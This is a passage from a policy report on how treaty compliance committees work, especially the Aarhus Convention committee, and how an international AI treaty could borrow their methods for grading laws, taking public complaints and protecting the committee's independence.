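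Atmospheric measurements therefore revealed what the committee could not have detected, but they did so slowly. The first warning was published six years after the rise began, and scientists needed another year to locate the source of much of it. The measurements could only narrow the source to provinces, so people on the ground had to find the factories.

### What an independent signal can and cannot settle

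A current dispute over another gas, HFC-23, shows that clear evidence of unexplained emissions does not always reveal who is responsible. HFC-23 is a very strong greenhouse gas that forms as a by-product when factories make certain refrigerants. Emissions estimates based on atmospheric measurements exceed those based on governments' reports and known industrial sources by 9,600 to 13,300 tonnes a year, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025). Expert panels found no new industry that could explain the gap.

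In November 2026 the Parties encouraged governments to share measurements voluntarily and asked for more analysis. They could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations, although the Multilateral Fund had already set aside $9.25 million for three pilot projects. Governments may support better monitoring in principle but hesitate to host a station that could expose their own industry or a neighbour's.

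Countries can detect each other's ozone-depleting gases in the atmosphere, but a hidden AI training run produces a file on a computer and sends nothing across a border that another country could use to measure it. Satellites can find a data centre but cannot show what it is computing. If a government left a training run out of its report, reviewers might find no discrepancy to ask about.

The campaigners' and journalists' work is easier to copy. Employees, suppliers and customers could know about an unregistered training run, and a reporter could find these people. But the CFC-11 investigators knew from the measurements that there was something to find and roughly where to look. People investigating AI companies would more often have to start from a tip, so a treaty would need to protect the people who provide tips.

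### CITES: grading national laws

CITES has a method that needs no measurements at all. It requires exporters, and sometimes importers, to obtain permits before they trade in protected animals and plants. A permit system fails if a country has no law behind it, so in 1992 the Parties told the secretariat to start reviewing national legislation. The secretariat checks whether each country's law does four things:

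- designates the authorities that issue permits and give scientific advice;
- prohibits trade that violates the treaty;
- penalises such trade;
- allows officials to confiscate illegally traded specimens.

The secretariat places laws that generally meet all four requirements in Category 1, those that meet only some in Category 2, and those that generally meet none in Category 3. A country with a low grade receives a deadline and can get help drafting legislation. If it makes too little progress, it can receive a warning from the Standing Committee, a group of governments that runs the treaty between its main conferences. The committee can then recommend that all Parties suspend commercial trade with that country in the species the treaty covers.

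The recommendation has force because other governments respond by refusing shipments. Fiji, which exported large amounts of coral for aquariums, faced a suspension in January 2002 and passed a law on endangered species before the end of that year. Somalia and Mauritania, which have much less legal wildlife trade to lose, have been suspended for many years. The threat works best on countries that want to sell something, as with the carbon markets under Kyoto.

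Most of the laws that the secretariat examined in the 1990s did not meet the treaty's requirements. By the mid-2020s, a little over half of the treaty's 185 Parties were in Category 1, the top grade. The grade is based on the text of the law, and many countries with good laws enforce them poorly. The United States and China are both in Category 1, and both are large markets for smuggled wildlife.

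Critics object that poorer states bear most of the suspensions. The countries suspended longest for lack of a law, such as Somalia, Mauritania and Liberia, are among the world's poorest. This does not prove that the Standing Committee is biased, because rich countries mostly had adequate laws already and could afford lawyers to write new ones. The committee has also acted against richer states for other failures. It recommended a suspension against Italy in the early 1990s for poor enforcement, and Mexico faced one in 2023 over its plan to stop illegal fishing that threatens the vaquita, a small porpoise. The suspension ended within three weeks, after Mexico revised the plan.

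The critics' argument about the penalty itself is stronger. A ban on wildlife trade hurts a poor exporter more than a rich importer, and a government recovering from civil war may be unable to pass a law however much trade it loses. Mexico, by contrast, had officials who could rewrite a plan in days. The long suspensions therefore fall on the governments that need help most, which is hard to justify unless the Standing Committee first makes sure they have received it.

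An AI treaty could copy the grading almost directly. A secretariat could check whether each Party's law names a regulator, prohibits unregistered training runs above a threshold, penalises violations and lets officials halt a run. It would need only the text of the law and competent lawyers. Even wealthy Parties could get poor grades. The United States would probably do badly because its federal arrangements rest largely on voluntary commitments, while the European Union would do much better. The grades would not show whether regulators used their powers, so the committee would also need the kind of file checks that aviation auditors make.

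### Four committees compared

The four treaties suggest that the source of a committee's evidence matters as much as the severity of its penalties. Kyoto's reviewers could visit a country and question its officials, so they found weaknesses that its reports left out. The Montreal committee had a wider range of responses but missed unreported CFC-11 production because it relied on data from governments. CITES reviewers can assess a country's laws without visiting, and Paris Agreement reviewers can tell immediately when a document is missing, but neither method shows what happens inside a company.

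| Body | Trigger | Main evidence | Consequence | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris committee | Automatic when a Party misses a filing or a required discussion; self-referral; the Party's consent for serious data problems | Public registry, Parties' reports, expert reviews | Letters, dialogue, help with a plan, findings of fact | Missing climate plans fell from 163 to 27 between July 2025 and November 2026, probably mostly for other reasons |
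| Kyoto enforcement branch | Expert reviewers' questions; a Party about itself or another | Expert reviews, including country visits | Suspension from carbon markets; deduction from the next emissions allowance | Six suspensions in 2008–2012, all later lifted; Canada left before the committee could assess its emissions |
| Montreal Implementation Committee | A Party about itself or another; the secretariat | Parties' own data, trade records | Assistance, caution, suspension of treaty rights | More than 1,000 recommendations by 2025; first formal suspension in November 2025; missed the CFC-11 emissions |
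| CITES Standing Committee, on national laws | The secretariat's review of legislation | Text of national laws | Drafting help, warning, recommended trade suspension | A little over half of Parties have adequate laws; the longest suspensions fall on poor states |

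## Let the public start a case: the Aarhus Convention committee

Unlike these four committees, the compliance committee of the Aarhus Convention accepts complaints from anyone, and nearly all its cases have begun with a complaint from the public. Governments signed the convention in Aarhus, Denmark, in 1998. It now has 48 Parties, according to Solicitors Journal's *UK defies Aarhus Convention compliance*, most of them in Europe and Central Asia.

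The convention gives people the right to obtain environmental information from public authorities, take part in environmental decisions, and go to court or a similar body when an authority ignores these rights or breaks environmental law (Martins, *Aarhus Convention*, 2026). A government owes these duties mainly to people in its own country, so a breach seldom harms other governments, and they have little reason to complain. But a resident who asks for a file on a polluted river and gets no answer knows about the breach at once.

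### Decision I/7 and the committee's members

The convention required its Parties to create a "non-confrontational, non-judicial and consultative" compliance procedure with some public involvement, but let them decide whether to accept complaints from the public. The Parties chose to accept them at their first meeting, in Lucca, Italy, in October 2002. The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which runs the convention's secretariat, published the rules in *Decision I/7 Review of Compliance* (2004).

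The committee began with eight members and now has nine. They serve as individuals, not as representatives of governments, and no two may come from the same state. Environmental organisations can nominate candidates alongside governments, and the Meeting of the Parties elects the members, by secret ballot if it cannot reach consensus. Each new member promises publicly to be impartial. The members are unpaid, and in March 2025 only two full-time staff supported them (Bechtel 2025, *2025 Aarhus Meeting of the Parties*).

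### Who starts the cases

Decision I/7 provides four ways to start a case. A Party can complain about another Party or report that it cannot comply itself. The secretariat can ask a government about a possible breach and must refer the matter to the committee if the government has not resolved it within three months, or six at most. One or more members of the public can also send a communication.

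Governments that disliked the public trigger got a way to delay it for up to about five years after joining. The public cannot complain about a new Party during its first 12 months, and within that time the Party may declare that it will not accept such complaints for up to four more years. It can withdraw the declaration early.

By 17 October 2024 the committee had received 210 communications from the public and three submissions from Parties, according to its vice-chair, Clément, in *Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee*. Clément also counted five requests from the Meeting of the Parties and four requests for advice, but listed no referrals by the secretariat. The public therefore started almost 99 per cent of the cases brought from outside the convention's own institutions.

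Two of the three submissions came from neighbouring countries with their own interests at stake. Romania complained in 2004 about a Ukrainian shipping canal through the Danube delta, and Lithuania complained in 2015 about a nuclear power station that Belarus was building near their shared border.

The secretariat came close to referring a case to the committee itself in 2004. It had asked Turkmenistan in March about a new law on public associations and had received no reply six months later. The committee chose to deal with the matter through a public complaint about the same law (UNECE 2004). At its September 2008 meeting, the committee again had no referrals from the secretariat and no new submissions from Parties (UNECE 2008). Secretariat officials depend on governments for their budget, so they may prefer to leave accusations to others.

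Cases can now also reach the committee through the Special Rapporteur on environmental defenders, a post the Parties created in 2021 to help people facing punishment or harassment for using their rights under the convention. No5 (2026), a British barristers' chambers, describes his first referral, which concerns the United Kingdom's treatment of climate protesters. One of them spent 113 days in custody before trial. The British government replied that the convention contains no right to civil disobedience. In February 2026 the committee was still working out a procedure for such referrals.

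### How a communication becomes a finding

A complaint is free to file. It must be in writing, on paper or electronically, and include supporting evidence. The committee must consider it unless it is anonymous, abusive, manifestly unreasonable, or incompatible with the convention or Decision I/7.

Complaints cannot be anonymous, but complainants who fear punishment or harassment can ask the committee to keep their identity and their information confidential. The committee may not then pass either to any Party, including their own government. It can also hold closed meetings to protect them. Other material is public, except for information that a Party supplies in confidence when reporting its own breach, and confidential information covered by the convention's exemptions, such as those for national defence and trade secrets.

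The committee next considers whether the complainant could have obtained a remedy at home. Many international human rights bodies reject a case unless the applicant has first tried every effective national remedy. The Aarhus rule is looser because the committee only "should" take available remedies into account, and it may disregard any that are unreasonably slow or obviously inadequate.

Two complaints against the United Kingdom in 2026 show how governments use this rule. One concerns a planned electricity substation in the Outer Hebrides, which drew 860 objections. Two objectors and one supporter spoke before the vote, and the complainant argues that the councillors never took proper account of the public's views. The government replied that the complainant should have asked a court to review the decision.

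In the other complaint, a charity says it could not safely challenge a subsidy for burning wood in power stations because the specialist tribunal does not cap the costs a losing claimant might have to pay. The government answered that the charity never gave the tribunal a chance to limit those costs, and could have gone to an ordinary court instead. Landmark Chambers' *Fresh Aarhus Challenges* calls the breach alleged in the first complaint "absurd", although the blog's contributors include barristers who have represented the government before the committee. When the post was written, the committee had not decided whether to admit either complaint.

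The second dispute is harder to settle early than the first. If the complaint is about the cost of going to court, the committee may have to examine that cost before it can tell whether the national remedy was adequate.

The committee sends each complaint it takes up to the government concerned, which has five months to reply. A government cannot hold up the case by staying silent. In 2005 the committee scheduled a discussion of a complaint about Belgium before receiving Belgium's answer (UNECE, 2005).

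The committee can ask for more information, consult experts and hold a hearing. It can gather information in a country only with the government's consent. The government and the complainant can both take part in the discussion, but not in drafting the findings and recommendations. Both then receive the draft, and the committee must take their comments into account before finishing it.

The committee sends its final findings to the Meeting of the Parties for endorsement. The ordinary meetings of 2017, 2021 and 2025 were four years apart, so findings that just miss one meeting can wait almost four years for the next. In the meantime, the committee can offer advice after consulting the government. If the government agrees, the committee can also make recommendations and ask the government for a plan.

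After endorsement, the committee follows up on the government's progress and reports to the next meeting. It may do less of this in future. In June 2026 the EU noted a proposal by its chair to reduce the committee's role in follow-up, according to the Council of the EU's *Thirtieth meeting of the Working Group of the Parties* (2026).

### From advice to suspension

The Meeting of the Parties decides what happens to a Party in breach. It must consider the cause, seriousness and frequency of the breach, and can choose one or more of these measures:

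- advice and help with carrying out the convention;
- recommendations to the Party;
- a request for a strategy with a timetable, followed by progress reports;
- recommendations on how to deal with the specific problem that a member of the public raised;
- a declaration of non-compliance;
- a caution;
- suspension of the Party's special rights and privileges under the convention;
- other consultative measures that are neither confrontational nor judicial.

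The list contains no fines and no compensation for the complainant. The committee also cannot cancel a building permit or order an authority to release a document. Suspension has less force than it had under Kyoto, where governments lost access to a market, because the Aarhus Convention gives governments few benefits of commercial value. The Parties voted to suspend Belarus's rights in 2021, and Belarus left the following year.

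### A growing queue

The public had sent the Aarhus committee 169 complaints (formally "communications") by June 2019, and the serial numbers given to new ones had reached 233 in 2026. The average has been about ten a year since the procedure opened. That would be a small workload for a court with salaried judges, but the committee's members had only about 20 meeting days a year for all their work. They normally met in Geneva four times a year for four days, and held three or four one-day meetings online.

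About 35 per cent of communications were inadmissible or closed without findings, according to Landmark Chambers' *A cornucopia of Aarhus news*. That figure combines communications the committee should never have received with admissible ones that ended early for other reasons, so it doesn't measure how many complainants wasted the committee's time.

Bechtel counted more than 90 findings on public complaints by March 2025. If 35 per cent of the 233 numbered complaints ended without findings, that leaves about 150, of which perhaps 50 or 60 were still open in 2026. The committee has averaged four or five findings a year, so clearing that backlog at the same pace would take more than ten years, even with no new complaints.

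According to Bechtel, the cases the committee was resolving in early 2025 mostly dated from 2015 to 2017. It has handled some later ones faster. *Case Law of the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee 2004-2025* (Schneider and Andrusevych, 2026) includes findings on complaints from 2020 and 2021 about the Netherlands, Spain and Portugal. In 2026 the committee discussed summary decisions on admissibility, which would save time on weak complaints but do little for the strong ones already in the queue.

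The caseload also gives a distorted picture of which governments behave worst. The casebook summarises 15 cases involving the United Kingdom and only one involving Turkmenistan. It leaves out findings that add nothing new to the law, but that is unlikely to explain the gap. Britain has many environmental organisations and lawyers who know the convention. In a country where activists fear the police, letting the public start cases may produce few complaints however badly the government behaves.

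### ClientEarth against the European Union

The committee's best-known case began on 1 December 2008, when the environmental law organisation ClientEarth complained about access to the EU's courts. *Access to justice on EU level* (Bechtel, 2021), written by one of ClientEarth's lawyers, describes the case in detail. The EU has been a Party since 2005, separately from its member states, so the convention's duties also apply to EU institutions.

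Under the EU treaties, a person can usually challenge an EU measure directly only if it affects them directly and individually. Someone who wants to protect clean air is affected in the same way as millions of others and so fails the test. According to Bechtel, nobody had passed it by 2021 in a case brought to enforce EU environmental law in the public interest.

The EU had created a partial alternative in 2006 with the Aarhus Regulation. An environmental organisation could ask an EU institution to review its own decision and could then challenge the reply in court. But the regulation covered only measures of "individual scope", meaning decisions about particular companies or people. The European Commission agreed to consider requests about permits for named companies to use hazardous chemicals or sell genetically modified products, and one about a body that monitored timber imports. It refused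 to review a general rule on pesticide residues in food, and two organisations challenged the refusal in court.

In its first findings, issued in April 2011, the committee concluded that the EU would be in breach if its courts continued as before and no adequate review procedure made up for it. It did not declare a breach, because the pesticide case was still pending and might solve the problem.

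For a while it seemed that it would, because in June 2012 the EU's General Court ruled that the regulation conflicted with the convention. In January 2015 the higher Court of Justice overturned that judgment, holding that the convention's wording was not precise enough for judges to test the regulation against it. ClientEarth asked the committee to resume, and after a second hearing the committee found the EU in non-compliance on 17 March 2017. ClientEarth's *Aarhus Compliance Committee finds the EU in violation* sets out two of the main faults. The regulation admitted only certain organisations, although the convention refers to "members of the public", and it left out measures of general scope.

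Until then, the Meeting of the Parties had endorsed every finding by consensus, with the support of the Party concerned. In September 2017 the EU proposed that the meeting merely "take note" of this one. The difference mattered because an endorsement shows that the Parties agree on what the treaty means, and courts can use that agreement to interpret it. Georgia, Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and environmental organisations objected. The meeting postponed the decision for four years, and the EU promised to keep looking for ways to comply.

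In June 2018 the Council, which represents national governments, asked the European Commission for a study and, if appropriate, a new law. The Commission presented its *Report on European Union implementation of the Aarhus Convention* (2019) as part of the response to the committee's criticism. It proposed an amendment on 14 October 2020 and asked the committee whether this would be enough. The committee held a hearing and answered within four months that the proposal would remove two of the restrictions but leave three others, including the exclusion of individuals.

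The EU adopted the amended regulation on 6 October 2021. It covers general measures and omits a proposed exception for measures that need further implementing rules. Individuals can also request a review if they show that the measure harms their rights more than the general public's, or if at least 4,000 people from five or more member states support the request. The Parties met less than two weeks after the adoption and endorsed the findings.

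| Stage | End date | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint to first findings | 14 April 2011 | 2 years 4 months |
| Wait for the EU courts | 13 January 2015 | 3 years 9 months |
| Second round, to the finding of breach | 17 March 2017 | 2 years 2 months |
| Finding of breach to amended law | 6 October 2021 | 4 years 7 months |
| Whole case | | 12 years 10 months |

The committee's two rounds took about four and a half years, just over a third of the total. The EU took slightly longer to change its law, and the rest was spent waiting for judges. The committee worked fastest when it advised on the draft amendment. By then it knew the subject and had a specific text to assess. The timing of the final law suggests that the approaching meeting also helped, since the EU could arrive with the problem largely solved and no longer needed to resist endorsement.

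In 2015 two Austrian organisations, Ökobüro and Global 2000, complained that the public could not challenge the Commission's approval of state aid, in their case British support for the Hinkley Point C nuclear power station. The committee found a breach in March 2021, but the amended regulation left one gap by still excluding such decisions. The EU got these findings postponed too, and in March 2025 Bechtel reported that the EU was "rushing" to carry them out.

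### Do governments follow the findings?

People who know the committee well generally think that governments respond to it. In *Ten years a chair*, Ebbesson (2025) argues that the committee has promoted compliance through careful legal work and dialogue, and that it is stronger than he expected in 1998. His main concern is that the committee is slow, even though its treaty requires national courts to give timely remedies. Bechtel credits the committee's findings with wider rights for environmental organisations to challenge German authorities, better public participation in Czech environmental assessments, and limits on the costs that claimants risk in British environmental cases.

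These judgements come from a former chair and from a lawyer whose organisation won the committee's most famous case. Both know the procedure in detail and have good reasons to value it. Gor Samvel's 2020 study in the academic journal *Transnational Environmental Law*, *Non-Judicial, Advisory, Yet Impactful?*, also describes the committee as influential, although it treats the findings as advice.

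Scholars disagree about the legal status of endorsed findings. Schneider and Andrusevych write that they have an "undisputed legally binding character", which Samvel's reading contradicts. Barritt and Leino-Sandberg take a middle view, that findings do not bind a Party directly but, once endorsed, become evidence of how all the Parties understand the treaty. This view best explains why the EU tried hard in 2017 to avoid an endorsement that carried no penalty.

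It is harder to show that the committee caused the changes that followed its findings. Britain limited costs in environmental cases in 2013, after the committee had criticised their expense. But the European Commission had also taken Britain to the EU's Court of Justice over the same problem, and that court's judgments are binding. The court put similar pressure on Germany to admit more claims by environmental organisations. In such cases the committee may have strengthened an argument that would have succeeded without it. The ClientEarth case is better evidence of the committee's influence, because the Court of Justice had declined to find fault with the regulation and the EU changed it anyway.

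A stronger test would compare all the findings, including those that governments ignored, with similar problems that nobody brought to the committee. It would also have to examine what officials do, because a government can amend its law on access to information as the committee recommends while its officials continue to refuse requests. The committee's follow-up may reveal this, but mainly if the original complainant or another organisation keeps sending evidence. Organisations with money and staff can do so for ten years, but a resident who objected to one substation may give up much sooner.

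### Weaker forms of public access

Governments have often given the public less power under other treaties. Even the Aarhus Convention's own protocol on pollution registers requires its Parties only to consider whether to accept information from the public, as Pitea notes. Environmental organisations called this a serious step back.

In North America, the public can complain, but governments decide whether an investigation goes ahead. Canada, Mexico and the United States created the Commission for Environmental Cooperation alongside their free trade agreement in 1994. People and organisations can file a submission claiming that one of the three governments is failing to enforce its environmental laws. The commission's secretariat checks the submission, can ask the government for a response, and may recommend a "factual record", a detailed account of the evidence.

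The secretariat can prepare this record only if at least two of the three countries' environment ministers agree. The accused government has a vote, and any two governments can prevent publication. The record contains no recommendations and no ruling on whether a government broke its obligations. The three countries kept these rules when they replaced their trade agreement in 2020.

The ministers have also used their vote to narrow an investigation. In 1999 environmental groups complained that the United States was failing nationwide to enforce its migratory bird law against loggers. The secretariat recommended a factual record, and in November 2001 the ministers approved one but limited it to two incidents in California. The record could establish what had happened in those two incidents, but not whether the United States had a general policy of not enforcing the law against loggers.

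The Aarhus Parties vote only after the committee has investigated and published its findings. They can refuse to endorse them, as they did with a recent finding about the United Kingdom, but by then anyone can read the evidence and the committee's reasoning. In North America, a minister can help stop an investigation before a report is written.

The Escazú Agreement of 2018, which Barritt and Leino-Sandberg call Aarhus's "sister treaty", gives similar environmental rights to people in Latin America and the Caribbean. Its compliance committee has seven independent members and accepts complaints from the public without a prior vote by governments. Public access is therefore close to the Aarhus model, but the consequences are milder. The committee must be "non-punitive", which leaves little room for suspending a Party's rights, and must pay particular attention to each country's capacities and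 circumstances. The Parties elected its first members in April 2023, and many single cases before the Aarhus committee have taken longer than the Escazú committee has existed.

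## Protect the committee from the states it reviews

A compliance committee judges the governments that elect its members, pay its staff and decide whether to endorse its findings. In November 2025 the Parties to the Aarhus Convention argued over all three at one meeting in Geneva. Four years earlier, Belarus had gone further and dissolved an organisation that had complaints before the committee. The drafters of an AI treaty could fix most of the weaknesses these disputes exposed, but each safeguard would give some governments a reason not to join.

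### Findings without an endorsement

On 3 October 2025 the committee adopted findings on a complaint that Friends of the Earth had made against the United Kingdom in 2017. According to Friends of the Earth's *Briefing* (2025), the committee found that the government had not let the public comment on the draft EU Withdrawal Bill before Parliament received it, and that the UK had no consistent system for consulting people on draft laws that could significantly affect the environment. The Meeting of the Parties opened 45 days after the committee adopted the findings.

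The EU had objected to short deadlines before. In statements collected in the Council of the EU's *Aarhus Convention and PRTR Protocol* (2021), the EU asked that Parties vote only on findings that had been final for six months and in draft for nine. The Council's *Draft Position Paper of the EU and its Member States*, written for the 2025 meeting, proposed a minimum of nine or 12 months. This would have postponed all or part of the decisions on eight countries, six of them EU members.

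Governments had a reasonable argument for more time. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) treats endorsed findings as binding and explains that ministers had to approve any formal EU position by 21 October, only 18 days after the committee adopted the UK findings.

However, the committee had met every deadline in the rules, and the Parties had followed the same timetable at six earlier meetings. Eleanor Sharpston, a committee member and former advocate general at the EU's Court of Justice, told the Parties that "you change the rules for the future, you do not retrofit them". Britain also had another objection besides lack of time. On 5 November Baroness Hayman, an environment minister, wrote in a parliamentary answer that the government "strongly" disagreed with the committee's interpretation of the convention.

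Accounts of the meeting differ on what Britain rejected. According to the Council of the EU's *Eighth session of the Meeting of the Parties to the Aarhus Convention* (2025), a note by the EU presidency and the Commission, the EU proposed to move recent findings to an extra meeting in 2026. The Parties agreed by consensus to postpone only the UK decision. Britain also reserved its position on any new interpretation in the decisions the Parties adopted.

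The legal academics Barritt and Leino-Sandberg write that Britain led the attempt, with EU support, and wanted to wait until 2029. They say the EU gave way after Sharpston and the committee's chair, Áine Ryall, spoke, but Britain refused to endorse any of the findings because doing so would mean "constitutional upheaval". Barritt and Day describe a narrower refusal in *Standoff in Geneva threatens Access to Environmental Justice*. Britain first tried to delay everything, but they say the two sets of findings it refused to endorse were both about Britain, one on draft laws and an older one on the high cost of going to court.

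The narrower account fits the outcome best. The Parties adopted the decisions on other countries by consensus, so Britain cannot have blocked them, and reserving a position is milder than rejecting a finding. But the Council note is also incomplete, because it omits the committee members' protests against the delay.

The refusal also affected a dispute that the Parties had already settled. In 2021 they had asked Britain for a timetable to reduce legal costs, and Britain had acknowledged the breach. The 2025 draft decision combined the follow-up on costs with the new findings. The EU's position paper would have removed only the new findings, but the Parties postponed the whole decision, including a 1 July 2026 deadline for a plan.

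The committee asked Britain for the plan anyway in April 2026. Landmark Chambers quotes the government's answer that providing the plan without an endorsement would not be "supportive of the long-term integrity of the Convention's compliance mechanism". The Parties will not return to the matter until 2029 unless they hold an extra meeting.

A government may still comply after obtaining a postponement. The EU obtained delays in 2017 and 2021 and changed its rules both times. In May 2025 the Commission created a way to challenge its state aid decisions on environmental grounds, and the committee concluded that this was enough. But by then complainants had waited four years since the finding, with no assurance that the EU would act.

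The voting rules make findings easier to block than to endorse. If consensus fails, three quarters of the Parties voting must approve a decision. With all 48 votes cast, that means 36 in favour, so 13 votes can block it. The EU has 27 votes, enough to block a decision alone. An AI treaty could reverse the default by having findings take effect six months after the committee delivers them, unless three quarters of the Parties vote in writing to reject them.

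Under that rule, the UK findings would have taken effect on 3 April 2026 unless Britain and the EU had persuaded eight more Parties to vote against them. Governments would have had six months to study the findings, with no four-year wait for a meeting. The threshold for rejection has to be high, because the EU could reach a simple majority alone. Each finding should also have its own vote, as the EU suggested in 2021, so that a dispute over one doesn't delay another.

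States that can no longer block findings may block appointments instead. At the World Trade Organization, rulings take effect unless every member, including the winner, opposes them. The United States objected to how the organisation's Appellate Body decided cases and blocked appointments to it, so the body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019.

### A Commission lawyer as a committee member

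The Aarhus Parties also argued over appointments at their 2025 meeting, when the European Commission nominated a member of its Legal Service to the committee. Norway and Switzerland objected, and Ryall threatened to resign (Langrand, 2025). The Commission withdrew the name and accepted a compromise candidate.

The committee's rules, published by UNECE, require members to serve "in their personal capacity" but do not mention serving officials. According to Barritt and Leino-Sandberg, Parties had always understood the phrase to exclude people who work for a government. One member, Eva Kruzikova, resigned when she took a permanent government post. The critics also cited the EU's staff regulations, which require officials to act "solely with the interests of the Union in mind". The Commission replied that it should not be compared to a national government, because its task is to act as the independent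 guardian of EU law.

The Commission's argument has some merit, since it takes governments to court for breaking environmental law and its lawyers know the subject well. But the committee had twice found the EU in breach over access to justice, and the Legal Service defends the EU's institutions in court. The nominee could have recused himself from cases against the EU itself, but many complaints against its 27 member states also involve EU legislation. He would have had to miss much of the committee's work or leave complainants doubting his impartiality.

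Officials sit on the Montreal Protocol's committee, but this is less of a problem there because most cases concern reported tonnages and no member of the public is accusing a government.

For an AI treaty, a clear rule would bar from the committee anyone who takes instructions from a government, a regulator or a frontier developer, or did so in the previous two years. An Aarhus member serves until the second ordinary meeting after the election, now about eight years, and can normally stand once more. A member who hopes for re-election has a reason to avoid offending governments, and a single eight-year term would remove that reason. Members could also stay in office until their successors take over, so that no state could empty the committee by blocking an election.

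### Voluntary contributions and unpaid members

The secretariat that supports the committee's unpaid members depends largely on voluntary contributions. In November 2025 it had only about $20,000 for 2026. The Parties still kept contributions voluntary, as the EU had proposed, and rejected a text that would merely have encouraged each of them to pay a suggested amount. They reaffirmed a minimum of $2,000 a year, which would raise $96,000 if each of the 48 Parties paid just that.

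EEB's *Call for action to address critical funding needed* (2026), a letter from environmental organisations dated 22 June, lists 28 Parties that had not paid for 2026, including the EU, Britain, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Switzerland. Turkmenistan has regularly missed payments since 2013, and Azerbaijan and Greece since 2018.

The letter also compares contributions with the amounts that the Parties had declined to recommend. Germany was $356,713 short, Britain $292,183 and France $213,241. None of these countries had broken an obligation, since the suggested amounts never took effect.

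According to the letter, the secretariat would have to let a junior official go by the end of June 2026, leaving the committee with part of one person's time instead of two full-time staff.

Martins, who writes for the European Environmental Bureau, a federation of campaign groups, believes some governments withhold money to weaken a body that criticises them. The list only partly supports this. It includes Britain and the EU, but also Switzerland, which defended the committee in Geneva. The letter also praises the EU's contribution for 2025, so its payment for 2026 may simply have been late. The secretariat lost staff regardless of the motives.

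The treaty could set a budget for several years, including pay for members, and fix each Party's share. The committee could then at least record a missed payment as a breach. If nine members worked 60 days a year at $1,000 a day and six staff cost $200,000 each, the total would be $1.74 million a year, a small sum for states with frontier AI companies.

A few of the states under review would probably pay most of the committee's budget, so it would need a reserve in case one of them stopped paying. As in the UN General Assembly, a Party two years in arrears could lose its vote, and it could then no longer vote against findings.

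### Belarus dissolves a complainant

Governments can also pressure the people who complain. The committee had examined Belarus's treatment of environmental activists since 2014, according to UN News' *Belarus*. *EU and Belarus politics overshadow Aarhus meeting of the Parties* (Bechtel, 2021) describes how Belarus dissolved Ecohome, an organisation with cases before the committee. In July 2021 the justice ministry demanded proof of Ecohome's address and a list of its members. Ecohome sent more than 1,000 pages, but the ministry called them insufficient and asked the Supreme Court to dissolve the organisation. The court did so on 31 August.

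The committee found that this was persecution and recommended that the Parties consider suspending Belarus's special rights. In October the Parties negotiated for three days, but Belarus would not agree to restore Ecohome. They then approved the suspension by 37 votes to four, in their first vote on a matter of substance. DeSmog's *Belarus Chastised for Persecuting Environmental Defenders* (2021) reports that Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan voted with Belarus against it, while Moldova abstained. Belarus did not reverse the dissolution by the 1 December deadline, so the suspension began on 1 February 2022.

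Belarus lost little of practical value. It could no longer sit on the convention's bureau, chair its bodies or host its meetings, according to Motolko Help's *Belarus was deprived of rights under the international environmental convention*. President Lukashenko still ordered his government to leave the convention in July 2022. In *Belarus to withdraw from Aarhus Convention* (2022), the state news agency BelTA blamed a "biased and discriminatory attitude". The convention requires only 90 days' notice, according to the United Nations' *Belarus* (2022), so the withdrawal took effect on 24 October.

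The sanction did not help Ecohome, and after Belarus left, its people could no longer complain to the committee about their government's later conduct. Arnika's *three years later* (2025), a presentation for campaign groups, adds that Belarus still put some of the committee's findings on access to information into national law in 2024. But people were afraid to use their rights, and no expert organisation remained to help them.

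A milder response would probably not have kept Belarus in the convention. Its government had been closing independent organisations since the disputed election of 2020. In November 2022, Belarus also withdrew from the procedure that let individuals complain to the UN Human Rights Committee, although that committee had imposed no such suspension.

The Parties were right to suspend Belarus's privileges, mainly to defend complainants in other countries. If they had done nothing, other governments would have seen that they could dissolve a complainant and keep all their privileges. The European ECO Forum's *NGO Statement on Belarus´ Withdrawal from the Aarhus Convention* (2022) calls the suspension a last resort after many exchanges. However, nobody has shown that it deterred another government.

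A two-year notice period would have helped a little, because Belarus would have remained bound until July 2024 and the committee could have kept publishing findings about it. But a government that is already leaving has little reason to answer letters, as Canada's reply to the Kyoto committee showed, so a notice period does more to protect the public record than to protect people.

### A rapporteur who can act quickly

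Only weeks passed between the ministry's demand and the court's ruling on Ecohome, too little time for the committee to act. The Special Rapporteur on environmental defenders runs a faster procedure for such cases. The Parties elected the first rapporteur, Michel Forst, a former UN rapporteur on human rights defenders, in June 2022. By then the court had dissolved Ecohome and Belarus was about to leave.

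Forst can contact public authorities directly and order immediate protection measures, according to EEB's *World's First Special Rapporteur on environmental defenders* (2022). These measures require the Party to stop the harassment. He can also write privately to a government or criticise it in public. If the harassment ends, he can close the complaint, which gives officials a reason to settle it early. He cannot force a government to obey, so his influence depends on how much that government cares about its reputation.

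He is busy with more than 100 complaints. Not all retaliation is as drastic as Belarus's. According to a draft decision for the 2025 meeting, Bulgaria failed to stop members of parliament and senior officials from making inflammatory statements that had the effect of harassing people who used their rights. The complaint dated from 2018, so the committee took about seven years to reach this finding, whereas a rapporteur could have written to the parliament within days.

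Forst's post is also vulnerable. In November 2025 Azerbaijan insisted on a vote over his re-election, which he won by 41 to one. The secretariat has warned that without new money, it would cut his procedure before any other service. An AI treaty should give its rapporteur a fixed share of the budget and require the post to be filled before the committee accepts its first complaint.

### What the protections cost in participation

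An AI treaty could have little left to supervise if it lost the United States or China, but losing a country with no frontier developer would do it limited harm. The table gives estimates of which governments each protection might put off, along with ways drafters could soften the protection.

| Protection | Who might stay out, and why | Softer version |
|---|---|---|
| Findings stand unless three quarters of Parties reject them | Great powers and states with strong parliaments, because others could change what the treaty requires of them | Apply the rule to findings of fact, and require a vote to approve new interpretations |
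| Six months to study findings | Probably nobody | None needed |
| No serving officials on the committee | China and small states, if most of their experts work for the government | Let officials join expert reviews but not decide cases |
| Fixed contributions | Poor states, and governments whose legislatures resist binding payments | Waive the fee for the poorest and cap every share |
| Two years' notice of withdrawal | Military powers, which want to be able to leave if a rival gains an advantage | Allow six months' notice, but let the committee finish open cases |

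Negotiators should give up long withdrawal notice before any of these other protections. Security treaties usually let states leave quickly. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice, and the 1987 missile treaty required six. An AI treaty that insisted on two years could lose an essential member, and a departing state would probably not cooperate during the notice period anyway.

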